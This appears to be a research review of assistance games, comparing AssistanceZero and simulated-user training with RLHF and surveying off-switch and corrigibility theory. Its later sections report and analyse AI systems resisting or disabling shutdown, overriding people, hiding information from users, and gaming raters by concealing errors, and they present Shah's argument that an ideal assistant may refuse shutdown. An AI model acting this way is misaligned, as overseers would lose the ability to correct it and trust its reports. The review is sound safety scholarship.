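Laidlaw and colleagues compared their final assistant with two modeled on the usual stages of language-model training. One learned to predict a builder's moves from 10,000 simulated games without seeing the goals, and acted only when confident, much as GitHub's Copilot completes code. The other started from this model and learned to copy the human helper in the recordings, as in supervised fine-tuning. With a piKL player, these two assistants built 2.3% and 2.9% of the house, while the final assistant, trained in the assistance game, built 26% and saved the player about 65 actions out of 245.

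Then 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human player, in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the fine-tuned assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several admired how it learned from corrections. For example, when a player broke one block of a wall that was too high, it would break others in the same row. The paper calls the assistant "nearly as helpful" as the expert in one place but describes a "sizeable gap" in another, which seems fairer.

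None of these comparisons included an RLHF assistant. The researchers explain that RLHF usually has no second player in the environment, and that raters would struggle to compare single moves because more than half of the assistant's moves are walking. They add that fine-tuning alone often performs nearly as well as RLHF in language models. But raters could have compared longer stretches of building, or finished houses. So the experiment shows an assistance game beating imitation, but it doesn't test the researchers' argument against RLHF.

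The imitation baseline was also weak. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions of a human helper to copy, though the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings to get the most out of them. Companies have far more example conversations. AssistanceZero could practise for as long as the researchers liked against a simulated person whose goals they knew. This is an advantage of the method, but it depends on a good simulated person, and theirs was based on five people.

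Finally, this is one game, and its players can't talk. The assistant can't ask what colour the roof should be. It can only watch, or build something and see whether the person breaks it. The game therefore didn't test the claim that an assistant would ask good questions, which is much of the case for using assistance games in chatbots.

### Language models

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) came close to carrying out Laidlaw and colleagues' sketch for chatbots, in which a simulated user and a judge know the task and the assistant does not. Suh, Raj and colleagues also worked at Berkeley, with some computing power from CHAI. They took real chatbot conversations, had a language model summarise what each user wanted, and gave the summary to a simulated user and two judges. The judges scored the quality of each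 whole conversation, which lasted up to five turns, from 0 to 10.

They used GRPO and did not need a tree search. GRPO is a relative of PPO that runs several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. PPO failed in Minecraft, but the network there began with no knowledge of people or houses. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about what people want, which probably makes it much easier to guess what a particular person wants.

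Whether the training worked depended on the simulated user. Most earlier projects prompted a language model to play the user, then tested the assistant with the same simulated user. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant with a prompted simulator and another with a simulator fine-tuned on what real users wrote. Then 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two of the assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at every turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the prompted simulator to the original, untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance, and preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original 58.1% of the time. Using a larger model as the prompted simulator didn't help significantly, but using a larger fine-tuned simulator did.

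Laidlaw and colleagues had mentioned fine-tuning the simulated user on real chats only as a possible extra. It now looks essential, just as the Minecraft assistant needed a human model built on recordings. But realism alone is not enough. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes simulators fine-tuned on real conversations as extremely poor at sticking to their assigned task. This is a serious fault in an assistance game, because the assistant can learn nothing about θ from a person whose behaviour doesn't depend on θ. The paper proposes starting from the imitator and then training it with a reward for both naturalness and faithfulness to the task, which is much the same compromise as piKL.

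On WildBench, a test built from real requests, Suh and colleagues' best assistant improved most over the role-play-trained one in creative writing and role play, with no significant difference in maths or coding. Their user study measured which reply people preferred at each turn, which is close to what RLHF already optimises and doesn't show whether people ended up with what they had wanted.

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, measured the second thing more directly. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request. The assistant could question a simulated user who knew the full description, and then had to write that description. Its reward was the share of hidden details it got right. It earned nothing for asking questions, unlike the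 agents that learned to ask "Is there any additional information?".

When allowed one question per hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 28% of the details and the trained model 78%. Without questions they recovered 15% and 14%, so the improvement came from learning to ask, not from better guessing. In a preregistered study, 76 people tried to reproduce a photograph by describing it to the assistant, which then wrote the prompt for an image generator.

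| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the dialogue | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People therefore got better results sooner and answered fewer questions, but both the questions and the answers were longer. This is good evidence that training with a simulated user can transfer to real people. However, the participants could see the photograph throughout, so they were more like the person in the 2016 game than like most users, who may not know exactly what they want. The trained model was also compared only with itself before training.

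The assistant also did not learn when to stop asking questions. M R and colleagues had trained it with a fixed number of questions and no penalty for asking. When they let it decide when to stop in simulation, it stopped too early and recovered between 7 and 13 percentage points less. An assistance game that penalized using the user's time would train the assistant to make this decision.

Other evidence from real users is weaker than it appears. UserRL, a 2025 set of simulated-user environments, was supported by a test with five real people, and M R and colleagues consider that test's protocol vulnerable to data leakage.

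### Assistance without a goal to infer

Some of the same Berkeley researchers have tried to avoid the inference problem by training assistants to increase a person's empowerment, or influence on what happens later. Empowerment is formally defined using the mutual information between the person's actions and the state some steps later, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other. This training needs no human ratings and no simulated user with a secret task. Earlier versions estimated empowerment through random simulated play or with a trained network, and were mostly limited to simple grids and video games.

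Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to code completion. They reason that a programmer typing boilerplate has little influence on the outcome, since anyone could predict the next line. An assistant should therefore write the predictable parts and stop where a real decision begins. They cut a human-written program at a random point and use a language model to estimate the probability of the text after the cut. The assistant then learns to produce the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. If the next four words have probabilities 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, the cumulative probability falls from 0.99 to 0.94, 0.85 and 0.25. With a threshold of one half, the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

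In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong baseline. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted less of what they had accepted, although it made 38% fewer suggestions. A simulated programmer solved more than twice as many problems with it as with the best alternative.

Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a special case of the assistance game, in which the person's influence stands in for their reward. This is formally reasonable, but it gives up what made the game distinctive, because the assistant has no way to find out that someone would rather it made the decision. The assistant also writes what the programmer would have typed anyway, which Laidlaw and colleagues criticise Copilot for doing. In Minecraft, the assistant that acted only on confident predictions was almost useless. Programmers liked a similar one, perhaps because code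 contains a lot of boilerplate, which language models predict very well. That may be enough for a product, but it doesn't help with requests where the hard part is finding out what the person wants.

### What the 2026 theory adds

AssistanceZero has no theoretical guarantee, but two papers from July 2026 examine what an efficient algorithm can guarantee. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues consider a game that repeats for $T$ rounds, with the person's goal changing between rounds, and compare the players' total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies.

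Their main idea is that choosing a good pair is a problem with diminishing returns. Suppose a user wants A, B or C with equal probability but can only say "one" or "two". If the assistant answers "one" by doing A, it satisfies a third of users. Answering "two" by doing B satisfies another third, while answering it with A again adds nothing. Once the assistant's replies are fixed, the user sends the signal with the best reply, so the only hard part is choosing the replies. Computer scientists call such problems submodular and know how to solve them approximately.

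The resulting algorithms run in time polynomial in the number of goals and actions. They guarantee $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best joint reward, minus a shortfall per round that becomes negligible over many rounds. If the best pair would earn 0.9 a round, the players eventually earn at least about 0.57. The total shortfall grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, or as $\sqrt{T}$ if the two players share a code at the start. After 10,000 rounds, the shortfall per round is therefore about 10 times smaller than at the start without the code and 100 times smaller with it.

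Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP. If RP = NP, fast randomised algorithms would exist for a huge class of problems believed to be hard, which very few computer scientists expect.

The limit applies to the worst case, so an algorithm may do much better on games with a helpful structure, such as building Minecraft houses. The guarantee is hard to use in practice because it requires the person to follow the algorithm too, and the assistant to see the reward after every round, which a chatbot's user rarely supplies. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of goals is also far too slow when there are $10^{400}$ goals.

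Lazarski and Fernández Fisac look instead for games that are easy to solve exactly. Their method assumes that the robot will know the goal for certain after the person's next move, so the rest of the game needs no planning over beliefs. This assumption is too optimistic for most games, but the method is exact when the person can signal each goal with a different action. In those games, the robot reasons in four steps: how a person would act alone, how a naive robot would interpret that, how a person who expected the naive robot would act, and how to respond to that person.

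This reasoning leads the robot in their block-building game to treat a block on the side as a sign of the first shape. The researchers prove that for this class of games, one round of such reasoning is enough to produce an optimal pair of strategies. They tested the method only on that game, which is still a toy example, though a robot could solve it while someone waits.

### An experiment that would settle it

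None of this tells a company whether it should replace RLHF. A useful experiment would start three copies of the same language model and give each the same computing budget and the same human data:

- The first copy gets ordinary RLHF on single replies.
- The second talks to a realistic simulated user for several turns, and its reward is that user's rating. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* already describes training of this kind, with the average rating across turns as the reward.
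- The third talks to the same simulated user, but its reward depends on whether it completed a task that only the user and the judge can see, minus a small charge for each question.

Comparing the first two would show what the second player adds, and comparing the last two would show what the hidden goal adds. Programming is the best place to start because hidden tests can score the results. The requests would have to be vague, since Suh and colleagues found no gain from better simulated users on coding tasks, where success depends mostly on problem-solving.

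The test would need real people with tasks of their own. Before the conversation, they would write and seal a description of what they wanted, and afterwards someone else would check the result against it. The researchers should also record how satisfied people were and how long they took, and include some requests so clear that a good assistant would ask no questions. If people prefer one assistant 55% of the time, the experiment would need about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference, and several choices by the same person don't count as independent.

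If the third copy completed more of the sealed tasks than the second, that would make Laidlaw and colleagues' case for applying assistance games to language models. If the two did equally well, most of the benefit would come from training over whole conversations, which laboratories could add to RLHF without adopting the theory. If the third copy did better only with simulated users, the obstacle would be the model of human behavior.

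## Would solving an assistance game make an AI safer?

Russell argues that a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them correct it. Researchers call a machine *corrigible* if it lets people change it or switch it off. Russell argues that a machine without this uncertainty might resist being switched off, even if it has no survival instinct, because it cannot pursue its goal while it is off.

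### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this argument into the small assistance game that Russell uses in his slides and textbook. In it, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A person who never errs lets the robot go ahead only when the action is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth

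$$0.6(1-e) \times 10 - 0.4e \times 10 = 6 - 10e,$$

which is more than 2 only while $e$ is below 0.4.

The same calculation works for any probability $p$ above one half that the action is good. Acting is worth $10(2p-1)$ and waiting is worth $10(p-e)$, so the robot waits only if $e < 1-p$. Since $1-p$ is the robot's chance of being wrong, it defers to the person only if it rates the person's judgement above its own.

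| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a faultless person | Robot waits if $e$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

A robot that is 99% sure will therefore override anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. It will tolerate more errors when there is more to lose than to gain. If the bad outcome were worth −100 instead of −10, it would defer to a person who erred up to 9% of the time.

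Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less when more is at stake. In their model, the person lets an action of value $U$ go ahead with probability $1/(1+\exp(-U/\beta))$, where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. With $\beta = 5$, the person chooses wrongly between +10 and 0 about 12% of the time, and between +100 and 0 about twice in a billion times. A robot that is 99% sure which option is better would override this person on the small decision and defer on the large one. This is reassuring if the model is right, but someone who can't follow an AI's plan won't judge it better because more depends on it. The researchers' example of an unreliable person is a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

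Making a robot less sure than the evidence warrants can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that got a noisy hint of what each customer wanted. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait, but it produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from, because a robot that knows too little about the person can't tell which plan to propose.

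*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines three assumptions behind the result: that the game is played once, that the person is rational, and that asking for feedback carries no penalty. Relaxing any of them slightly can make the robot stop deferring. The third matters because, in the table, a robot that is 99% sure gains only 0.1 by consulting a faultless person, so it will act alone if the penalty for consulting is larger than that. With a possible loss of 100, it gains 1 and will accept a penalty ten times as large. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and think that nearly corrigible behaviour might still prevent the worst outcomes.

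Later versions of the game reach a weaker form of the main conclusion. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person sends a signal about their preferences, and the robot uses a machine learning model to estimate their utilities from it. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about those utilities, and even then it may disable the switch.

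### When the AI's model is wrong

The robot makes these calculations with its own probabilities, starting from a prior that its designers supply. Suppose the true chance that the action is good is 0.6, but the prior is 0.99, and the person errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4, so it acts. Using the true chance, acting is worth 2 and waiting 5.5, so waiting would have been better.

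Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a worse case. An AI can take a safe option worth 1 or a gamble worth $2 - 52\theta$, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In one case in ten, a sign error in the AI's reward function makes it value the gamble at $2 + 52\theta$, which is always more than 1. It then takes the gamble whatever it learns about θ and whatever the person orders, including a shutdown. When θ is 1, the person loses 50. This loss occurs in 5% of all cases, so even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be $0.95 \times 2 - 0.05 \times 50 = -0.6$. Carey says that a wrong prior could cause the same problem.

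Carey then tries some repairs. If programmers make the AI obey shutdown commands unconditionally, the person can order the safe option and shut the AI down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. This works until the AI finds a way to avoid receiving the command. A large reward for shutting down would make even an AI that is working properly switch itself off. A reward that exactly matches what the AI expects to earn by continuing works if avoiding the switch leaves the AI worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small gain, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts.

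An AI with a fixed goal and the same sign error would do just as badly, so this is hardly a reason to go back to fixed goals. Carey objects to relying on uncertainty in place of a shutdown mechanism, since people most need to shut an AI down when its designers have made a mistake. He wants a small module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is wrong, and he thinks describing such a system within CIRL is quite feasible.

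Obedience has a drawback too, since a robot that always obeys can do no better than the person giving the orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots with the wrong list of things a person might care about. Robots with irrelevant items on their list obeyed too much but still did better than blindly obedient ones, while those with missing items obeyed too little and sometimes did worse.

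An example shows why missing items cause disobedience. Suppose a car compares routes only by journey time and fuel use, and there are three routes. One is quick and economical, one is slow and uses a lot of fuel, and the third is exactly halfway between them on both counts. No matter how the car weighs time against fuel, it will never rate the middle route strictly best. If the driver orders the middle route for its views, the car will treat the order as a mistake and override it. If scenery were on its list, the car could account for the order.

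Milli and colleagues propose a check for this. The robot obeys the first ten orders, then works out what share of them it would have followed if each had been the first order it received. If the share is low, its list is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In simulation, robots that made this check did better than those that didn't when items were missing, and equally well when none were. Carey points out that the check relies on the rest of the robot's model being right. If the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one, it can predict the person's choices perfectly and still always do the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, it will never obey an order to shut down.

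Milli and colleagues also found that a cruder robot, which ignores its prior and picks the preferences that best fit the person's orders, can be safer than the theoretically optimal one. The cruder robot's behaviour doesn't depend on its assumption about how often people err, whereas a wrong assumption may change what the optimal robot does. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience until then.

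### Wants and mistakes

An AI can't learn from behaviour alone which of a person's actions are mistakes. Suppose the person presses the off switch every time the AI proposes a certain plan. At least three explanations fit:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The plan stopped | Always picks the better option | Presses the switch |
| The plan carried out | Always picks the worse option | Presses the switch |
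| Nothing in particular | Presses out of habit | Presses the switch |

Bayes' theorem compares explanations by how likely the observed behaviour is under each. The behaviour was certain under all three, so after a million presses the AI's probabilities are in the same ratio as at the start. The same problem applies to everything a person does, because any behaviour that fits someone with certain wants who chooses well also fits someone with the opposite wants who chooses badly. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help, because reversing both the wants and the skill barely lengthens the explanation.

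Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found that a robot could not be corrected in the block-building game. The difficulty there is milder, because the robot can overcome it by expecting its partner to choose informative moves. That doesn't help the robot tell what a person wants from the person's mistakes, because it faces the same confusion when the person tries to inform it.

Designers therefore have to assume something about how people choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a formula in which people are more likely to choose better options. This rules out a person who always picks the worse option, but it also settles harder cases that it shouldn't. Someone who smokes every day and says they want to stop may want to smoke, or may want to stop and keep failing. A model that counts only actions will help them get cigarettes even if they want to stop.

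The usual reply is that designers know much more about people than a record of their choices shows. They know that people err more when they are tired or hurried, and that people often report regret. But using this evidence also requires an assumption, such as that people rarely insist, calmly and repeatedly, on the opposite of what they want. That seems reasonable, but the system's safety then depends on it, and if it is wrong, the AI cannot correct it however much it observes people.

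### Fully updated deference

MIRI's main objection, which it calls the problem of fully updated deference, applies even if the designers get everything right. The AI defers because the person knows something it doesn't, but it would do even better to learn this by watching the person. Once it has learned all it can, it no longer has a reason to defer.

In the off-switch game, this can happen quickly. Suppose the robot gives the action a 0.6 chance of being good, and the person errs 5% of the time. The person says "go ahead", an answer 19 times as likely if the action is good than if it is bad. This raises the odds that the action is good from 1.5 to 28.5, a probability of about 0.966. If the robot can now either act or hand the final decision back to the person, acting is worth 9.32 and handing it back is worth 9.16. The robot would still benefit from free advice, but it would no longer let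 the person decide.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised a similar problem. In their game, the person's choice is the only source of information about what the person wants. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

Shah accepts that an ideal assistant would sometimes refuse to let people switch it off, and doesn't mind. He argues that parents who cared perfectly about their toddler's interests would not kill themselves because the toddler, in a rage, wished them dead. He gives a similar answer to the complaint that a fully updated assistant is just another machine with a fixed goal. People distrust fixed goals because they expect designers to get them wrong, but an assistant would work hard to get its goal right. If it had a billion years ahead of it, it could spend a thousand years on one question and use only a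 millionth of its time. This would be worthwhile if the answer had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything that followed.

Shah's answer assumes that the assistant considers the true goal possible and interprets people's behaviour correctly. Scott Alexander (2022), in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It would accept correction about the colour but not about making paperclips, because its designers gave zero probability to people not wanting them. If an assistant is well specified, people should want it to act on its own judgement when it knows better than they do. But nobody can tell from outside whether it is well specified, and the off switch is most useful when it isn't.

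### How large an error is too large

Shah himself raised the possibility that assistance games have narrow safety margins. A slightly wrong model of the human might produce a slightly wrong reward, and a powerful AI that maximised it might cause a catastrophe. He wasn't convinced that this would happen easily, because people give a lot of evidence that they don't want to be murdered, and a small error in the model shouldn't outweigh all of it.

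Another participant in the discussion thought the danger would be greater if the AI learned only from what people do to achieve their goals. Such an AI would have to infer how people rank distant futures from the way their actions today make each one more or less likely. Standard models of choice handle this badly. Taken literally, they predict that if a short computer program could bring about a humane utopia, anyone who wanted that utopia would probably spend today writing the program. Nobody does this, so the AI might wrongly conclude that people don't want the utopia.

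A small error in an AI's model of human behaviour could matter because it compounds with each observation. Suppose the model makes each observed action look 1% more likely under the wrong goal than under the right one, when in fact both make it equally likely. After 1,000 actions, the odds have shifted by a factor of $1.01^{1000}$, about 21,000, in favour of the wrong goal. As the AI gathers more data, it becomes more confident in the wrong goal and so less willing to defer.

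Speech may help because one sentence can provide more evidence than hundreds of actions. If people's statements about what they want are right 95% of the time, each one shifts the odds by a factor of 19. Four independent statements shift them by a factor of about 130,000, enough to outweigh the thousand misread actions. Shah similarly replied that any realistic version would learn from what people say, and people can say that mass slavery would be terrible. The AI couldn't trust everything it heard, but he thought it plausible that enough work on the human model would lead to acceptable results.

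The other participant was unsure what an algorithm should do with speech, because words are vague. Asking people to compare whole courses of events is also difficult, because they first need the right information about what happened. Shah left this to future research. He agreed that an assistant that might not let people switch it off leaves less room for error, and suggested using capable AI to help develop a good human model while people can still turn that AI off. But then people need some other way to keep control until the human model is good enough.

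### When one side sees less

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows at least as much as the robot. This is already untrue of assistants that search the web and return only a summary, and it will be less true of more capable ones. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues at CHAI, including Russell, worked out what happens when each side sees something the other doesn't.

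In their main example, a person wants to delete some files and has either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. The AI has code that suits only one of the versions and can see which, but doesn't know which version the person has. The person knows the version but can't judge the code. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
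|---|---|---|
| Person has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Person has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person does best to approve the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which yields 1 on average. The AI does better if it runs the code for version 1.0 without asking, which loses at most 1, and waits only when it has the dangerous code for version 2.0. The average is then $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75$. So under the best pair of strategies, the AI bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time.

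Giving the person more information can make the AI defer less. Garber and colleagues describe a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0 in which the AI always waits if the person can see only the first digit. If the person can see the whole number, the AI runs one kind of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, because the person can now infer from a request for approval which kind of code the AI has, and use that to decide whether to approve it. Giving the AI less information can also make it defer less. Letting the AI send even one more message may change it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

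If the AI can tell the person everything it has seen, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the AI always defers, which solves the problem in theory. But the AI never needs to defer if the person can tell it everything. Garber and colleagues also consider a person who doesn't draw conclusions from the AI's decision to ask, which they think is more realistic. Giving that person more information can lower the joint payoff, so the AI may have a reason to withhold it.

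Garber and colleagues argue that an AI that bypasses people for their own good is still a concern, because the payoff in an assistance game may not include everything people care about. An AI that avoids shutdown to maximise that payoff could therefore do something people would reject. Their game has only one round and no penalty for asking for feedback, and they don't claim that their examples are typical.

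Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, found that an assistant that shares a person's goals perfectly may still hide things from them. In one example, a person asks for a list of available versions of some software, and only the assistant knows which will work. If it can't send a message, its best move is to remove the versions that won't work from the list. In a more troubling example, the assistant wants to learn what kind of computer the person prefers, so it makes two similar machines look like different kinds and watches which one the person picks.

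People's errors give the assistant another reason to hide information. Suppose one of two settings is worthless and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and the person chooses by the formula from the off-switch game with $\beta = 1$. With a full manual, the person learns the exact values. They almost always choose correctly when the difference is 7 but often err when it is 1, and they average 3.86. With a short summary, the person learns only which setting is better, so they see an expected difference of 4 and average 3.93. The assistant should therefore hide the manual.

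An assistant has no need to hide things if it and the person can communicate in both directions and the person responds sensibly. Emmons and colleagues don't expect this to be enough in practice, because reading messages takes effort and the two sides may misunderstand each other. They simulated a game in which the person picks one of five products and the assistant can conceal some of them. When the person chose almost at random, the best assistant concealed as many as it could, in effect making the choice itself. A shared goal therefore doesn't guarantee that an assistant will be open with people or leave decisions to them.

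Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* drops the idea that deference should follow from uncertainty. It gives the AI five separate goals in strict order of priority, so that a lower goal can never outweigh a higher one. Deference and keeping the off switch usable come first, followed by truthfulness, low impact and finally the task. Nayebi claims this is the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, and that it covers games where each side has only some of the information. An AI that always deferred would score 1 instead of 1.75 in the file-deletion game, which may be an acceptable loss. But programmers would still have to define deference correctly and get a trained system to follow the ranking.

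### Several people with different wants

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the two players in the off-switch game could, at the extreme, stand for the human race and all AI systems. But the human race doesn't have a single θ. Suppose a household assistant has time for one job. It can mend Ann's bicycle, which is worth 3 to her and nothing to Bob, or clear Bob's gutters, which is worth 5 to him and nothing to her. If the assistant adds up their preferences, as Russell's book proposes on a larger scale, it should clear the gutters.

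If the assistant relies on what the two tell it, Ann can get her bicycle mended by claiming that the repair is worth 10 to her. In a game with one person, misleading the assistant lowers that person's own reward, so they have a reason to teach it well, but with two people, each can gain by teaching it something false. The problem extends beyond this particular rule. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when there are three or more options, any voting rule that lets every option win will sometimes reward somebody for misstating their preferences, unless one voter always decides.

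The assistant could give more weight to actions that require a sacrifice than to words. If Ann had to give up something worth 4 to her to make her claim look like a 10, she would lose more than the 3 she would gain by lying. But this favours people who can easily make the sacrifice, and it works only when people do some of the work themselves.

The off switch also becomes less informative. If Ann controls it and a plan is worth 5 to Bob and −3 to her, she will press it. The assistant can infer that the plan is bad for Ann, but not that it is bad overall, so if it maximises the total value, it has a reason to stop her. A commercial assistant has to deal with a user, the company that deploys it and everyone its actions affect. The proofs about deference cover only one person, so a designer would have to decide whose instruction to stop counts before applying them.

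### What RLHF rewards instead

The laboratories' main method has a different weakness. A system that maximises ratings gains from anything that makes its work look better. Emmons and colleagues compare the two approaches using an example in which an assistant installs software. The installation works half the time, and errors go unrecorded unless the assistant turns on logging. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't.

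Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and both players get 0. With a log, the person runs it only after a successful installation, and both players get 0.5 on average. The best assistant in an assistance game therefore turns on logging and reveals its own failures. If a rater instead scores the installation 1 after a success message and 0 after an error message, logging earns 0.5 on average. If the rater sees no messages and gives the benefit of the doubt with a score of 0.8, training favours leaving the log off. A rater who knew that half of these unlogged installations had failed would score them 0.5, and the system would gain nothing by hiding the errors.

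Emmons and colleagues cite work by Lang and colleagues that proves two risks of this kind when raters can't see everything. A system may make its work look better than it is or waste effort on impressing the rater. They also cite experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead people. This evidence is more direct than any evidence for assistance games, since no comparable experiment has shown that a language model trained in one misleads people less.

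In theory, an assistance game does offer a safety advantage, because the assistant gains nothing from approval it hasn't earned, though it may hide information for the person's benefit. This holds only if the training signal matches the theory. In Laidlaw and colleagues' sketch for chatbots, the judge knows the user's task and so can't misunderstand the request, but it can still overlook a hidden fault in the work. An assistant that learned to exploit this would be in the same position as a system trained on ratings. Programs that check the result, such as hidden software tests, are harder to exploit but cover fewer tasks.

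Assistance games compare less well with RLHF on accepting correction. An assistant that is 99% sure of its plan overrides a person who errs 5% of the time, which is correct under the theory. RLHF can reward a model for stopping whenever a user tells it to, however sure it is, as long as raters can see whether it stopped. Neither method determines what the trained model will do in situations unlike those in training, which is Shah's doubt about learned programs. But a laboratory can train a model directly to obey stop instructions, without needing it to be uncertain about anyone's goals.

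## Did the agenda reach the laboratories in another form?

An idea can influence a company without appearing in its published training method, since researchers there may adopt its description of the problem or the company may hire people who know it. Shah has said that CHAI did a lot of the early work on RLHF, and that its work on CIRL probably did little to make ChatGPT and its rivals so much like assistants. Both claims can be checked against the author lists and citations of the papers that led to those products, though these don't show ideas that spread through conversation.

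### Who wrote the papers behind RLHF

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught programs to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the score. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. These choices trained a reward model, as raters' choices do in today's RLHF. The person had to judge less than 1% of what the program did.

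"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" had six authors. Three worked at DeepMind, two worked at OpenAI, and Tom Brown gave no employer. None listed Berkeley. The paper credits its basic approach to work that Akrour and colleagues published in 2012 and 2014, and its method of asking for comparisons to a 2012 paper by Wilson and colleagues, all from before CHAI opened. It cites Russell among those who had warned about misaligned objectives. It also cites his early work on inverse reinforcement learning, but rejects that method for tasks that people can't demonstrate. After crediting Akrour and Wilson, it adds that the work could be seen as a "specific instance" of CIRL in which the person can only state preferences. This looks more like a comparison than an acknowledgement of influence.

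The method reached today's assistants through four later papers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) built a research agenda for DeepMind around it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to language models at OpenAI. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) studied networks that predict human choices, as part of Anthropic's first work on a general assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the method to train InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT.

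| Paper | Laboratory | Authors who were also on the 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | DeepMind | Leike, Martic, Legg |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | OpenAI | Christiano, Brown, Amodei |
| Askell and colleagues, 2021 | Anthropic | Brown, Amodei |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | OpenAI | Christiano, Leike |

All six of the 2017 paper's authors appear on later papers, and every later paper has at least two of them. Some had a say in what a laboratory worked on, since Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind and Dario Amodei went on to run Anthropic. None of the CIRL paper's four authors is on any of the five papers. Abbeel came closest. He worked at OpenAI in 2016–2017, when Christiano and Amodei were there, so the two groups could easily have talked.

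Shah's claim about early work is therefore too strong if RLHF means this particular method. The claim is easier to defend if RLHF means learning rewards from people in general, which CHAI's students worked on from the start. Leike and colleagues, for instance, cite inverse reward design as one way for a user to tell an agent what they want. Some expertise also moved towards Berkeley: Khanh Nguyen had worked on training text generators with human ratings before becoming a research fellow at CHAI.

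### How much of the game survived

The 2017 method resembles CIRL more closely than the author lists suggest. Its hidden θ is the reward function behind the person's choices, and the person can only prefer one of two clips, call them equal or decline to compare them. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their scores. The spread between the predictors is a rough stand-in for a belief about θ.

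Averaging is also the right way to use such a belief if the assistant will learn nothing more, because

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t; \theta)\right] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[R(s_t, a_t; \theta)\right].$$

An assistant that maximises the left-hand side can treat the average reward as the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give their robot the same rule for the phase when it works alone.

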